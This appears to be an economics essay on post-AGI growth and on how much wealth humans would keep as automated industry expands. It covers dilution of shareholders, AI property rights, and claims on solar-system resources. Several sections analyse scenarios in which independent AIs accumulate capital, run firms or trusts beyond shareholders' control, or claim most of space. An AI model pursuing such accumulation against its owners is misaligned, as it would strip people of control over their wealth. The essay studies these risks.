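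Economists have mostly forecast slow growth. In the survey that Davidson found most comprehensive in 2021, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth data for the twentieth century only and had not mentioned advanced AI. Binder criticises a Nobel laureate's more recent forecast, that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, because it essentially froze AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Binder argues that people who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. That seems right, so we can't learn much about growth in one camp's scenario from the other camp's figure.

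Cunningham and colleagues looked within AI research for signs that progress could keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help find even better algorithms. This loop sustains itself only if each round improves AI enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI systems. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the next doubling to come just as quickly, research effort must also double, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress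 slows unless companies add people or chips.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. But even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the wider economy, because AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at most paid work.

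In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. On the simple model, one measure would be the share of a new machine's cost that goes to wages, including wages paid by suppliers and by their suppliers. While that share remains large, building more machines still requires more workers. If it fell toward zero, output from capital could grow without more labour, perhaps well before overall GDP showed anything unusual.

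### What could hold growth back

Some tasks may resist automation and limit growth in the rest of the economy. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is doubtful if it requires a surgeon or a chip engineer. Still, twentyfold growth alone would reduce a fixed endowment to 5% of the total. It would also make the remaining human work scarce and valuable, so people might earn high wages and could save some of them.

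Governments could forbid much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might prevent explosive growth, but think this would usually require lasting global cooperation. Binder expects the robot factories to move to whichever state or country allows them, and in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* he defends yearly doubling even under heavy regulation. The person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because input-output tables contain no information about what voters or governments would permit.

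The obstacle of energy is easier to measure. By Binder's figures, enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil. An economy powered entirely by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 45% a year instead of 79%, and one powered by nuclear plants would grow at 50%. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high.

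Factories also take time to build, and the delay matters more when everything else is doubling. If buildings tied up capital for two years before they produced anything, growth would fall from 79% to 49%. Binder expects average delays of only two or three months, because robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months and most of the materials would arrive partway through. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

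These rates apply to an economy already designed to expand. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for that, and the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Chip production might take longer. One reader of the first part thought chip-making could become the main bottleneck after a few doublings, and Binder said he had not investigated it in detail.

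Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. If people remained the only final customers, their wants would limit how fast the economy grew. Others answered that rival states could always spend more on weapons, and that owners with large ambitions could always use more factories. If so, the fastest growth would come from owners who want expansion for its own sake.

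### The limit set by waste heat

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. Heat from nuclear or fossil fuel adds to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun, so the planet gets hotter until it radiates the extra amount. This would happen even if industry emitted no greenhouse gases.

The warming effect of waste heat is tiny today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But it grows in proportion to energy use. By their formula, a hundred times today's energy use would warm the surface by about 1.2°C, and a thousand times, which is only about ten doublings, would warm it by about 11°C.

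Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. This would require about 22,000 times today's energy use, or a little over 14 doublings. If energy use grows at a continuous rate r, it would reach that level in about 10/r years, which is 333 years at 3% and 67 years at 15%. The higher rate is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which made up 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024. The 67-year estimate therefore applies only if all energy use starts growing as fast as this small part. Earth would become unlivable for people well before its surface reached the boiling point.

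Solar power heats the planet less, because the sunlight would arrive anyway. Panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If they reflect a tenth of the light, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives extra heat equal to at least a fifth of the power collected. But all the sunlight that reaches Earth is only about 8,600 times today's energy use, so even covering the whole planet with perfect panels would allow only 13 doublings of energy use.

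Better technology could produce more wealth from each unit of energy, so these are not strict limits on wealth. But they give an expanding industry a strong reason to move into space, where it could collect more sunlight and release its heat without warming Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, but that doesn't affect the physics.

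### Three growth paths

The following table is for owners who hold everything at the start and whose endowment stays fixed. For owners who start with less, the result is the table's figure multiplied by their starting share.

| Path | Doubling time | Share after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (3% a year) | 23 years | 74% | 41% | 5% |
| Fast (30% a year) | 2.6 years | 7% | 0.04% | 4 parts in a trillion |
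| Very fast (doubling yearly) | 1 year | 0.1% | 1 part in a billion | Less than 1 part in 10³⁰ |

The slow path continues present growth and requires no more automation than economists usually expect. The fast path is set at Davidson's threshold, which is slightly slower than Binder's machine economy when owners consume part of its output. The very fast path is close to Binder's result when owners consume almost nothing. Even this path isn't an upper bound, because Binder assumes the production methods of 2017. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that factories designed without human workers in mind could grow faster, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* adds a later stage in which microscopic machines do the building.

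On the two faster paths, the years are counted from full automation, after the economy has been rebuilt for growth. Wealth may also lag behind output at first. If required returns rose from 4% to 15%, as in the earlier example, wealth would lag by a factor of nearly four. That would delay the fall in the share by about two doublings, or five years on the fast path and two years on the very fast one. Once returns settled, wealth and output would again grow at the same rate.

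The table also ignores physical limits. If each unit of wealth still took as much energy to produce as it does today and industry stayed on Earth, growth would have to stop after 13 doublings at most, and the fixed endowment would level off at about 0.01% of the total. The very fast path reaches that point in 13 years and the fast path in about 34. The share could fall further only with energy from beyond Earth or much more wealth from each unit of energy. The Sun's entire output allows only about 44 doublings from today's energy use, so a hundred yearly doublings would require both the extra energy and the greater efficiency.

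## Working out who would own newly built capital

New machines, data centres and firms could belong to people who already invest, to the founders and staff of new firms, or to AIs. The human share of wealth stays at 100% when wealth passes from old investors to new founders, since both are human. It falls only if AIs own wealth, or if firms and funds hold it on behalf of nobody. There is no direct historical evidence of how much AIs would own, because all new owners so far have been people. But history does show how much of an economy's growth tends to go to new owners instead of existing ones, and AIs might one day take the new owners' place.

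### What an index fund misses

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, in proportion to each company's market value. Many firms grow fastest before they are listed on a stock exchange, while their founders, early staff and private backers own them. By the time such a firm sells shares to the public, the price already reflects that growth, and the fund has to find the money to buy them. The fund's investors therefore miss the early growth, though they often think of the fund as a stake in the whole economy.

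The investment managers Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, measured how far existing shareholders fall behind economic growth, first by comparing growth in dividends per share with GDP growth. Total profits of American companies had stayed at about 8 to 10% of GDP since 1929, but each share received a shrinking part of them because old companies issued new shares and new companies kept appearing. Across 16 countries between 1900 and 2000, dividends per share grew 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. The gap was 2.3 points in the seven countries that escaped serious war damage and 4.1 in the other nine.

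Bernstein and Arnott's second method used only American stock prices. If the total value of all listed shares rises tenfold while the average price rises fivefold, the number of shares has in effect doubled. From the end of 1925 to the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices did, equivalent to 2.3% more shares each year. Someone who held 1% of the market at the start and never bought or sold would have held 0.18% at the end. Bernstein and Arnott called this "the Two Percent Dilution".

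This kind of dilution reduces an owner's share but doesn't necessarily make the owner poorer. Suppose a firm worth 100 has 100 shares and sells 10 new ones for a total of 10. The old shareholders now own about 91% of a firm worth 110, so their holdings are still worth 100. They could also have kept 100% of the firm by buying the new shares themselves, for example with their dividends.

The same data show how much difference reinvestment made. The last column below is the total return, including dividends, minus economic growth. Shareholders could have spent that fraction of their wealth each year and still kept pace with the economy.

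| Countries, 1900–2000 | Real return on shares | Real GDP growth | Could spend each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven without serious war damage | 6.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Nine with serious war damage | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Japan | 4.2% | 4.2% | Nothing |
| Italy | 2.7% | 2.8% | Less than nothing |

If an American had reinvested every dividend, their holdings would have grown comfortably faster than the economy, at least before taxes and fees. The two percent dilution is therefore a cost to owners who spend their dividends, and shouldn't be treated as a growth gap for all investors. In Japan and Italy, however, even the holdings of owners who spent none of their dividends only just kept up with the economy or fell slightly behind.

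Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change could make a peaceful country resemble a war-damaged one, because obsolescence destroys the value of old equipment as bombing does. If so, investors in an AI boom might do about as well as Japanese investors did. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because shareholders in the damaged countries lost wealth to destruction, political upheaval and sometimes confiscation, and respect for property rights would rule out confiscation. But an AI boom could make equipment obsolete much faster than anything did in the twentieth century.

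### Gains that nobody can buy in advance

Some of the growth that investors miss isn't for sale. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which new generations arrive with new ideas. The newcomers reduce existing firms' profits by competing with them, and make older workers' skills less valuable. Older people would like to insure themselves by buying part of what the newcomers will create, but the newcomers haven't arrived yet and so can't sell it to them.

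The three economists call the resulting danger *displacement risk*. It helps explain why shares in fast-growing companies have tended to earn less than shares that are cheap relative to their firms' assets. Fast-growing companies do relatively well when innovation hurts everyone else, so investors accept a lower return in exchange for that protection. Gârleanu and colleagues compared how much households of different generations consumed to estimate the size of the risk, and the results supported their model.

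AI could make this problem better or worse. Nobody can own the people who will start companies in twenty years, but if AIs that found companies are property, today's investors can buy them, or buy shares in the firms that will build them, and so own part of what they create. If the AIs own themselves, investors are in the same position as the older generation in the model.

Even today's innovators are becoming harder to invest in. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. If a firm explained its secrets well enough to reassure small investors, it might also reveal those secrets to competitors. Large investors can examine the firm privately, so they are willing to pay more for its shares.

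The effect on an ordinary investor depends on how much better private firms do than public ones. Suppose public firms return 30% a year during a boom, and private firms, with 19% of all capital, return 45%. The average return is then 32.85%, so someone who owns only public firms lags the average by 2.85 percentage points. The excess return on private firms makes up about 9% of all returns.

Part of it reaches the public anyway. Microsoft's shareholders own part of OpenAI through Microsoft, and private firms borrow from banks that lend out ordinary people's savings. Trammell and Patel also note that the developers of a new technology usually keep only a small part of the profits it makes possible. Most of the growth that railways enabled went to people who bought and sold goods, few of whom owned railways. An old manufacturer that uses AI well could gain more from it than many AI companies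 do.

If investors cannot buy private AI firms, they may overpay for public ones. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explores this by modeling a sudden jump in AI productivity. In the paper's main example, the jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from public AI stocks more than triple, while those from other stocks rise by a fifth. AI stocks therefore pay the most when households most need the money. Even a 1% chance of such a jump each year makes the price of AI stocks, relative to their dividends, roughly double that of other stocks.

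Public AI stocks are therefore a hedge, but an expensive one, and not everyone can increase their holdings at once. The model assumes that the household's share halves, so it provides no evidence about how much people would lose. The paper also calls for unusual caution because AI agents wrote everything after the preface, and Chen warns in the preface that one of the later propositions is wrong as written. The winners in the model could also be human founders, which would leave the human share at 100%.

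### Who would take the founders' place

Most people who become very rich without first being rich investors do so by founding companies. Trammell and Patel point out that this keeps old fortunes from growing without limit relative to new ones. They expect this effect to end once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital", because the profits of a firm started by an AI would go to whoever owned the AI. New fortunes would then go mostly to people who already had capital.

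This would be bad for the typical person's share. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stocks held by households, while the poorest half owned 1%. But it would protect the human share better than today's system does, because even the founder's stake would belong to the firm's investors. Independent AIs threaten the human share because they could keep that stake.

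The stake an AI founder could keep depends on whether its skills stay rare. Beren argues that a new economy favours people with rare new skills. Many people have money to invest, but few know how to build the new kind of firm, so founders can bargain for most of the gains. This describes Silicon Valley well, but it is less clear that it describes AIs, because a successful AI founder can be copied. If thousands of equally good copies compete for investors' money, each has to accept a small stake, and most of the profit goes to whoever supplies the computers and factories. An AI could bargain for more only if it had knowledge that others could not copy, or if the law limited copying.

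### Indexing and leakage

Beren argues more broadly that nobody can invest in the whole of an economy that is changing this fast. During a technological revolution, most of the growth comes from a few sectors, and often from new firms. A fund that holds the leading companies of the old economy will miss much of that growth. No fund today holds every start-up in Silicon Valley, let alone the world. An ordinary saver may reach some of them through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund, but each intermediary takes a fee. Some of the best young firms also need so little outside money that they never offer investors much of a stake.

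Even investors who own all the existing capital might fail to keep all the new wealth. Suppose people own every computer and rent them to independent AIs at 10 units an hour. An AI that can earn 12 from an hour of computing keeps 2, and one that can earn 15 keeps 5. To collect everything, the owners would have to know what an hour was worth to each AI and charge each a different price. Beren thinks this is impossible in a new industry, where the AIs would understand their own business far better than the owners. The AIs could invest what they kept and would then no longer depend entirely on human capital.

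He describes the result as a geometric decline. If existing owners lose even 1% of new value to newcomers in each round of growth, the newcomers become owners too, and the original group's share keeps shrinking. He guesses that existing owners today keep less than half of new value.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that people start with everything and everyone reinvests all their income. AIs keep a fraction λ of the return on human capital and the whole return on their own. The human share after total wealth has doubled n times is then

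s = 2^(−λn)

| Part of the return that leaks to AIs | Human share after 10 doublings | After 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 81% |
| 5% | 71% | 35% |
| 10% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.003% |

Any permanent leak eventually reduces the human share to almost nothing, as Beren says, but growth would have to stop at some point, and a 1% leak would do limited damage before then. A 50% leak would be nearly as bad as owning no new capital. The result depends on whether AIs could keep a few percent of the return on human-owned capital or a large part of it. Today's start-ups are poor evidence on this, because AIs might not be as scarce as human founders.

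The formula also assumes that AI owners lose none of their return to people. But they would face some of the same problems as human owners when they invested with one another or traded with people. If human capital lost 10% of its return to AIs, and AI capital lost 1% of its return to people, the human share would fall towards one eleventh, or about 9%, and stay there. If both lost the same percentage, the human share would settle at half.

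### Could people simply hire equally good AIs?

People with their own AI agents would not need to understand the new economy themselves. If those agents were loyal and as capable as any independent AI, they would know as much, find the same young firms and bargain just as well. Christiano's argument about windfalls relies on the same idea. Trammell and Patel similarly expect people with the same budget for investment advice to eventually get equally good advice.

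The reply works well against the claim that humans would be too slow or ignorant to invest, but it requires loyal AIs to be as cheap and effective as independent ones. If making an AI loyal reduced its returns from 30% to 27%, for instance because it had to wait for human approval, its owner would have a growth gap of 3 percentage points. Even a perfectly loyal agent can't buy a stake in a firm that accepts no investors, and it can't stop its owner from spending.

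Trammell and Patel also think a specialised trading firm might at first earn more than an ordinary investor who spent the same amount on AI advice, because the firm would have spent years collecting private knowledge. They expect such advantages to fade as the knowledge becomes outdated. But large investors could keep another advantage if managing ten times as much money costs less than ten times as much, because they could then afford better advice for each unit they invest. Small investors would have to pool their savings to match them.

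So the reply defeats only part of Beren's case. If humans had equally good agents, their capital would earn about the same return as AI-owned capital, but AIs could still acquire capital if they were able to earn and keep money.

### Wages and property for AIs

Several people have proposed that AIs should be able to do that, mostly out of concern about violence. Assadi argues that AIs with assets would leave human owners alone. He also thinks that denying AIs any rights would give them a shared reason to revolt. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. By Assadi's account, they assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. His own argument also covers a world in which human labour is worthless and people live entirely off their property.

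Assadi adds that companies would have a strong reason to train AIs that wanted to repay them, because a company would no longer own what its AI earned and would recover its costs only if the AI chose to pay. This matters for the human share because AIs that gave most of their wages to their makers would accumulate little. However, repaying the cost of training would be enough to keep the company in business, and an AI could keep anything it earned beyond that.

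Zvi expects AIs that can own property to get the best returns, and he concludes that they will end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property rights. But he also thinks AIs that cannot own property would find it hard to do business.

His conclusion requires AIs to earn more than they cost to run, as well as have the right to own property, because they begin with nothing. Competition among AIs could push their wages down to the cost of their own computing power, much as computing costs set human wages in Restrepo's model. AIs would then have nothing left to invest, and the income would go to the owners of the computers. AIs could save if they had scarce skills, if the law set minimum wages for them or limited copying, or if people gave them money.

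Once AIs own some wealth, they need a lasting advantage to take over the rest. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth and get no further wages or gifts. If people spend 4% of their wealth each year and AIs spend nothing, the human share falls from 99% to 1% in about 230 years. If returns are 30% and people spend half of theirs, AI wealth grows 15 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, and the same fall takes about 61 years.

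Higher returns alone would increase AIs' share of wealth only slowly. If AIs earned 33% a year and people earned 30%, the human share would take about 300 years to fall from 99% to 1%. AI wealth could not keep growing at 33% for that long. If growth ended after AI wealth had doubled thirty times, people would still own about 94% of all wealth.

AIs might not save more than people, either. Assadi imagines an AI that wants paperclips and spends its income on them. It would accumulate no more capital than a person who spends everything on holidays. If it cares about how many paperclips will ever exist, it might instead invest for a very long time before buying any. The most patient AIs would come to own most AI wealth, and the most patient people most human wealth. Zvi's "all the capital" therefore also requires that no people with large fortunes both save as much as the most patient AIs and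 hire equally good agents.

His objection is therefore right that AIs' share of wealth would rise if they can own property, earn more than their costs and keep saving more than people. That share would approach "all" if this continued without limit. But growth could end long before AIs owned nearly everything, unless AI wages are high or people spend a large part of their returns.

### What the law allows now

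At present, AIs cannot own property. Only legal persons can, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies, and the law treats an AI system as something they own or use. An AI agent with the password to a bank account or the key to a digital wallet can control the money in practice, but the money legally belongs to the person or organisation the agent acts for. Granting property rights to AIs, as Assadi proposes, would require a change in the law.

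An AI might not need that change, because a company can already own land, hire workers and buy other companies. If an AI ran a company, the company's wealth would still count as human as long as people held the shares. The shareholders could normally replace the directors and demand dividends. Beren doubts they would succeed, because even human managers know far more about a company than its investors do. He adds that someone with a tiny stake in each of thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them.

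Suppose a company's managers reinvested all profits forever and the shareholders could never force them to pay anything out. The company's assets might double every few years, but its shares would be worth very little, because nobody pays much for a claim that will never yield any money. This could happen while people still owned the company in name, and the AI that ran it would not need any rights.

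Foundations and some trusts have no shareholders. A founder gives them money for a purpose, and trustees or directors manage it. The law usually expects some of the trustees or directors to be human, but those humans could approve whatever an AI recommended. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of all income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. Zvi finds it odd that they expect this of trusts but do not consider AIs. A trust whose only purpose was to grow, with an AI managing its investments, would behave like a patient AI that owned property.

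Whether such wealth counts as human depends partly on the definition. A foundation's assets can reasonably be counted as human wealth if it pays for hospitals or scholarships, because people benefit from it, but they don't belong to humans in any useful sense if no person can ever receive anything from it. The human share could therefore fall a long way without any court or parliament deciding that an AI is a person. This would happen if people gave money or founders left shares to such organisations, and the organisations spent less than everyone else.

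### Three estimates of the growth gap

The growth gap has two main parts. One is the leak, which is the fraction of the return on human-owned capital that goes to AIs or to organisations that serve no person. The other is how much more of their wealth people spend than those AIs and organisations do. Founders' gains are not a separate part, because they count as human if the founders are human and as part of the leak if not.

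The estimates below assume that capital returns 30% a year, as it might in the fast growth path, and that the non-human owners start with nothing and spend nothing. The gap is much wider at first, because even a small leak is large compared with the little wealth these owners have, and then settles at the figure in the table.

| Estimate | Lost to non-human owners | Spent by people | Long-run growth gap | Years until human share is 50% | Years until it is 1% |
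|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% of the return | No more than AIs spend | 0.3 points | 231 | 1,535 |
| Middle | A tenth of the return | 3% of wealth a year | 6 points | 18 | 88 |
| High | A third of the return | Half of what remains | 20 points | 5 | 26 |

The low estimate uses the smallest leak in Beren's argument. It assumes that competition keeps AIs' wages close to their costs, that people have equally good investment agents, and that the people who own most human wealth reinvest nearly all of it. The long times in this row mostly show that growth would end first. If the law continued to bar AIs from owning anything, and organisations without human beneficiaries stayed small, even this estimate would be too high, and the human share would stay close to 100%.

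The middle estimate assumes a leak about as large as the excess return on private firms in the earlier example, but with non-human owners rather than human founders receiving it. It also assumes that people spend slightly less than shareholders in the undamaged countries could have spent over the twentieth century without falling behind the economy. Neither assumption seems extreme for a world in which AIs may own property, but together they halve the human share in under twenty years.

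In the high estimate, people lose a third of their returns, which is still less than Beren thinks existing owners lose today. They spend half of the rest, perhaps because they see little point in saving when they are getting richer every year. Binder assumes a similar rate of consumption.

These figures are judgements about a hypothetical world, and the middle one is not an average. They also depend on fast growth. If capital returned only 5% a year, the middle and high assumptions would both give a gap of about 3.5 points, because half of a small return is not much to spend. It would be most useful to find out how much AIs could keep after paying for their own computing power, since this determines whether they could start to accumulate wealth without gifts.

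## Measuring what is unowned in space and how soon it could be used

An expanding industry needs energy and raw materials. Nearly all the energy and raw materials in the solar system are beyond Earth, and almost none of them have an owner. In the allotment formula, U is the value of newly owned resources as a multiple of all existing wealth. If U were based only on the physical quantity of resources in space, it would be in the billions. At today's costs, those resources are worth close to nothing, because nobody can yet collect and use more than a trace of them.

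### Energy

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules. That is an average of about 19 trillion watts. The sunlight figures below come from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*.

| Energy flow | Watts | Multiple of human use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 |
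| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | About 9,000 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.86 × 10²⁶ | About 20 trillion |

If humans owned all the sunlight that reaches Earth and nothing else, they would own about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's light would receive about 2,200 times as much as the whole Earth does.

### Matter

The material for those collectors is easiest to get from small bodies without air. A launcher on the Moon can throw rock straight off the surface because the Moon has no atmosphere to slow it and much weaker gravity than Earth. The planetary and lunar masses in this table are from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet*, and the lifting energies are calculated from the escape velocities it lists. The asteroid belt's total mass is only about 4% of the Moon's, according to the magazine *Astronomy*.

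| Source | Mass in kilograms | Least energy to lift 1 kg off it for good |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 63 megajoules |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | 9 megajoules |
| The Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | 3 megajoules |
| Asteroid belt | About 3 × 10²¹ | Close to zero for most asteroids |

The asteroid belt alone may contain enough material to surround the Sun with mirrors. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a swarm of mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, made mostly of metal film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An iron film of that thickness covering the whole sphere at that distance would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, which is a thousandth of Mercury's mass or roughly a ninth of the asteroid belt's. Struts and generators would add to the weight, but there would probably still be enough bulk material, though some rare element needed for electronics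 might run short.

### Why physical size is not economic value

A resource adds to wealth only the value left after subtracting the cost of reaching and developing it. Suppose a solar collector in space would sell power worth 100 units over its lifetime and cost 90 to build and launch. The right to use the site is then worth 10, and only that 10 belongs in U. The other 90 is newly built capital, which belongs to whoever paid for the collector. If the collector cost 110, the site would be worth nothing, regardless of how much sunlight it received.

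If cheaper launches cut the cost to 40, the right to use the site would be worth 60. But other people would then build collectors too, and if they sold enough power to halve the price of power, the right would be worth 10 again.

For very large expansions, the fall in price matters more than anything else. Suppose energy sources make up 5% of all wealth, and industry in space brings a billion times today's energy supply into ownership. That would be one part in 20,000 of the Sun's output. A billionfold increase is nine tenfold increases, and if each one cuts the price to a tenth, the new energy is worth as much as the old energy was, and U is 0.05. If each cuts the price to a fifth, U is about 26. If each halves the price, U is about 98,000.

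The next table puts these three values into the allotment formula, for humans who own 90% of everything beforehand.

| Value of U | Humans get none of the new energy | Humans get 30% | Humans get 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (small) | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| 26 (middle) | 3.4% | 32% | 90% |
| 98,000 (very large) | 0.0009% | 30% | 90% |

If U is small, humans could ignore space and keep most of their share. In the middle case, they would already lose nearly all of it by staying out, even though the price of energy would fall by a factor of about two million. The calculation leaves out the loss to owners of existing energy sources as prices fall, but on these assumptions that loss can't exceed 5% of wealth.

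How far the price of energy would fall depends on how much industry there was to use it. If nothing else in the economy grew, the small case would be the most plausible of the three, since natural resources have earned a roughly constant share of world income for half a century. But if machines multiplied as fast as the energy supply, energy might not become cheaper. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that using all the Sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion if raw materials do not run short. Most of the new wealth would then consist of machines in space, and an estimate would have to account for who built them as well as who held the sites.

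### From rockets to self-reproducing industry

Rockets could start this expansion but not complete it. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the lowest practical launch price for Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, at about $13 per kilogram, which covers little besides propellant and ground operations. Even at that price, launching the film for a complete swarm from Earth would cost about ten million times the $400 trillion that Davidson gives for the world's productive capital.

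The alternative is to launch a small factory that builds more factories from local rock. It would mine the Moon or an asteroid, refine the metal, and power each step with sunlight. Earth might have to supply chips and other complicated parts for a long time, but these weigh little. Once the industry was large enough, it would put many separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, an arrangement called a *Dyson swarm* after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

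In 1980, NASA had a design for a self-reproducing factory on the Moon, and Robert Freitas worked out a fusion-powered probe that could copy itself. The self-copying part of his probe would weigh 500 tons, and each copy would take 500 years, largely because the machine would gather fuel so slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg call his assumptions extraordinarily conservative.

Whether these resources could be used within a human lifetime depends on how quickly a factory can reproduce itself. A 500-ton factory would have to double about 49 times to reach the weight of the film. That would take about 25,000 years at Freitas's pace, or about 49 years at one doubling a year, which is close to Binder's estimate for automated industry on Earth. But Binder's machines start with the products of some 400 existing industries, and a factory on an asteroid would have almost none of them nearby.

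### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known estimate of how fast a swarm could grow is Armstrong and Sandberg's. They wanted to show that spreading between galaxies would be easy for an advanced civilisation, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens. As a step in that argument, they calculated how long it would take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. They made five assumptions:

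- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power that reaches Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power throws material into space, and the rest goes to processing it or is lost.
- Turning material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

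On these assumptions, Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. The first square kilometre of mirror would deliver about 3 gigawatts, enough to launch roughly 34 kilograms of rock off the planet every second. In five years, that would supply material for almost 700 more square kilometres, so the five-year delay does little to slow the growth. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the details hardly change the result, as long as the collectors can power the production of more collectors.

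But that feedback loop requires the most doubtful technology. The calculation assumes fully automated mining and manufacturing, and the paper describes artificial intelligence and self-reproducing machines as plausibly available "over the next few millennia". The 31 years begin only once those technologies exist. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to build the mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to multiply along with the power supply.

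Heat may be a worse problem. Removing most of Mercury in four years on Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget would take more than 10²³ watts. If 1% of that became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to be hotter than 3,000°C to radiate it away, and iron melts at about half that temperature. Armstrong and Sandberg mention worries about cooling the planet's core but do not quantify them. A thin swarm would avoid most of the difficulty because it needs so little of Mercury's mass.

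The figure is therefore best taken as a theoretical bound. Known physics does not obviously rule out a swarm within a few decades of the first self-reproducing factory, and the five-year delay might be too long for very capable machines. But this does not make such a project likely in any particular century.

### Would the first arrival take everything?

The main uncertainty in Davidson's argument about space is whether a small lead could turn into ownership of nearly everything. He asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources, or only about 60%.

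A simple reason to expect 60% is that if everyone has the same technology and starts at the same time, claims should be proportional to the resources each party can spend on claiming. Christiano assumes the same about windfalls. Davidson adds that other countries might foresee the leader taking everything and refuse to allow it, since the leader would then be strong enough to dominate them.

A head start would increase the leader's share. Suppose the leader has 60% of the economy and everyone else has 40%, each party's industry in space starts out in proportion to its economy, and all of it doubles at the same rate until there is nothing left to claim. If the leader starts one doubling early, it ends with 75%. A three-doubling head start gives it 92%, and a six-doubling one gives it 99%. To reach 90%, it needs a head start of about 2.6 doublings, which is about two and a half years if industry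 doubles yearly but sixty years if it grows as slowly as today's economy.

Latecomers could catch up by sending more equipment. Someone who started three doublings late would need an initial factory eight times as large as the leader's, which is feasible if the leader's was small. Someone ten doublings late would need one about a thousand times as large. Latecomers would also have some warning, because most of the territory would be claimed in the last few doublings. Three doublings before the last rock is claimed, seven eighths of the resources would still be unowned. By then, though, latecomers would need either an industry similar in size to the leader's or an agreement the leader had reason to keep in order to get a share.

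Location might give the leader another advantage, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade a latecomer's collectors further out. The leader could also win acceptance by promising not to interfere with other countries at home. Davidson thinks it might be able to make that promise credible, which would give those countries less reason to resist. He leaves the question open and sets aside military force.

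The head start seems to matter most here. If several parties could build self-reproducing factories, each would have a strong reason to start immediately, and a lead of three doublings would be hard to keep. Such a lead is easier to imagine if one party kept the technology secret or controlled the only cheap way to reach orbit.

Davidson argues that without an advantage of this kind, space can entrench a lead but not create one. Suppose better technology has temporarily given one country 90% of world output. If growth were confined to Earth, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and slow down, and the others would catch up. But if the countries divide the solar system while the leader still has 90%, it gets 90% of the sunlight and raw materials, and the others can no longer close the gap by catching up in technology.

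By the same reasoning, if claims are proportional to wealth, humans would get the same fraction of space as they own of everything else when it is divided. They would receive 90% of the solar system if they held 90% of all wealth, but only 10% if their share had already fallen to 10%. The date of the division therefore matters as much as the amount divided. But AI-owned firms with only a tenth of all wealth could take 90% of the solar system if they started more than six doublings before everyone else.

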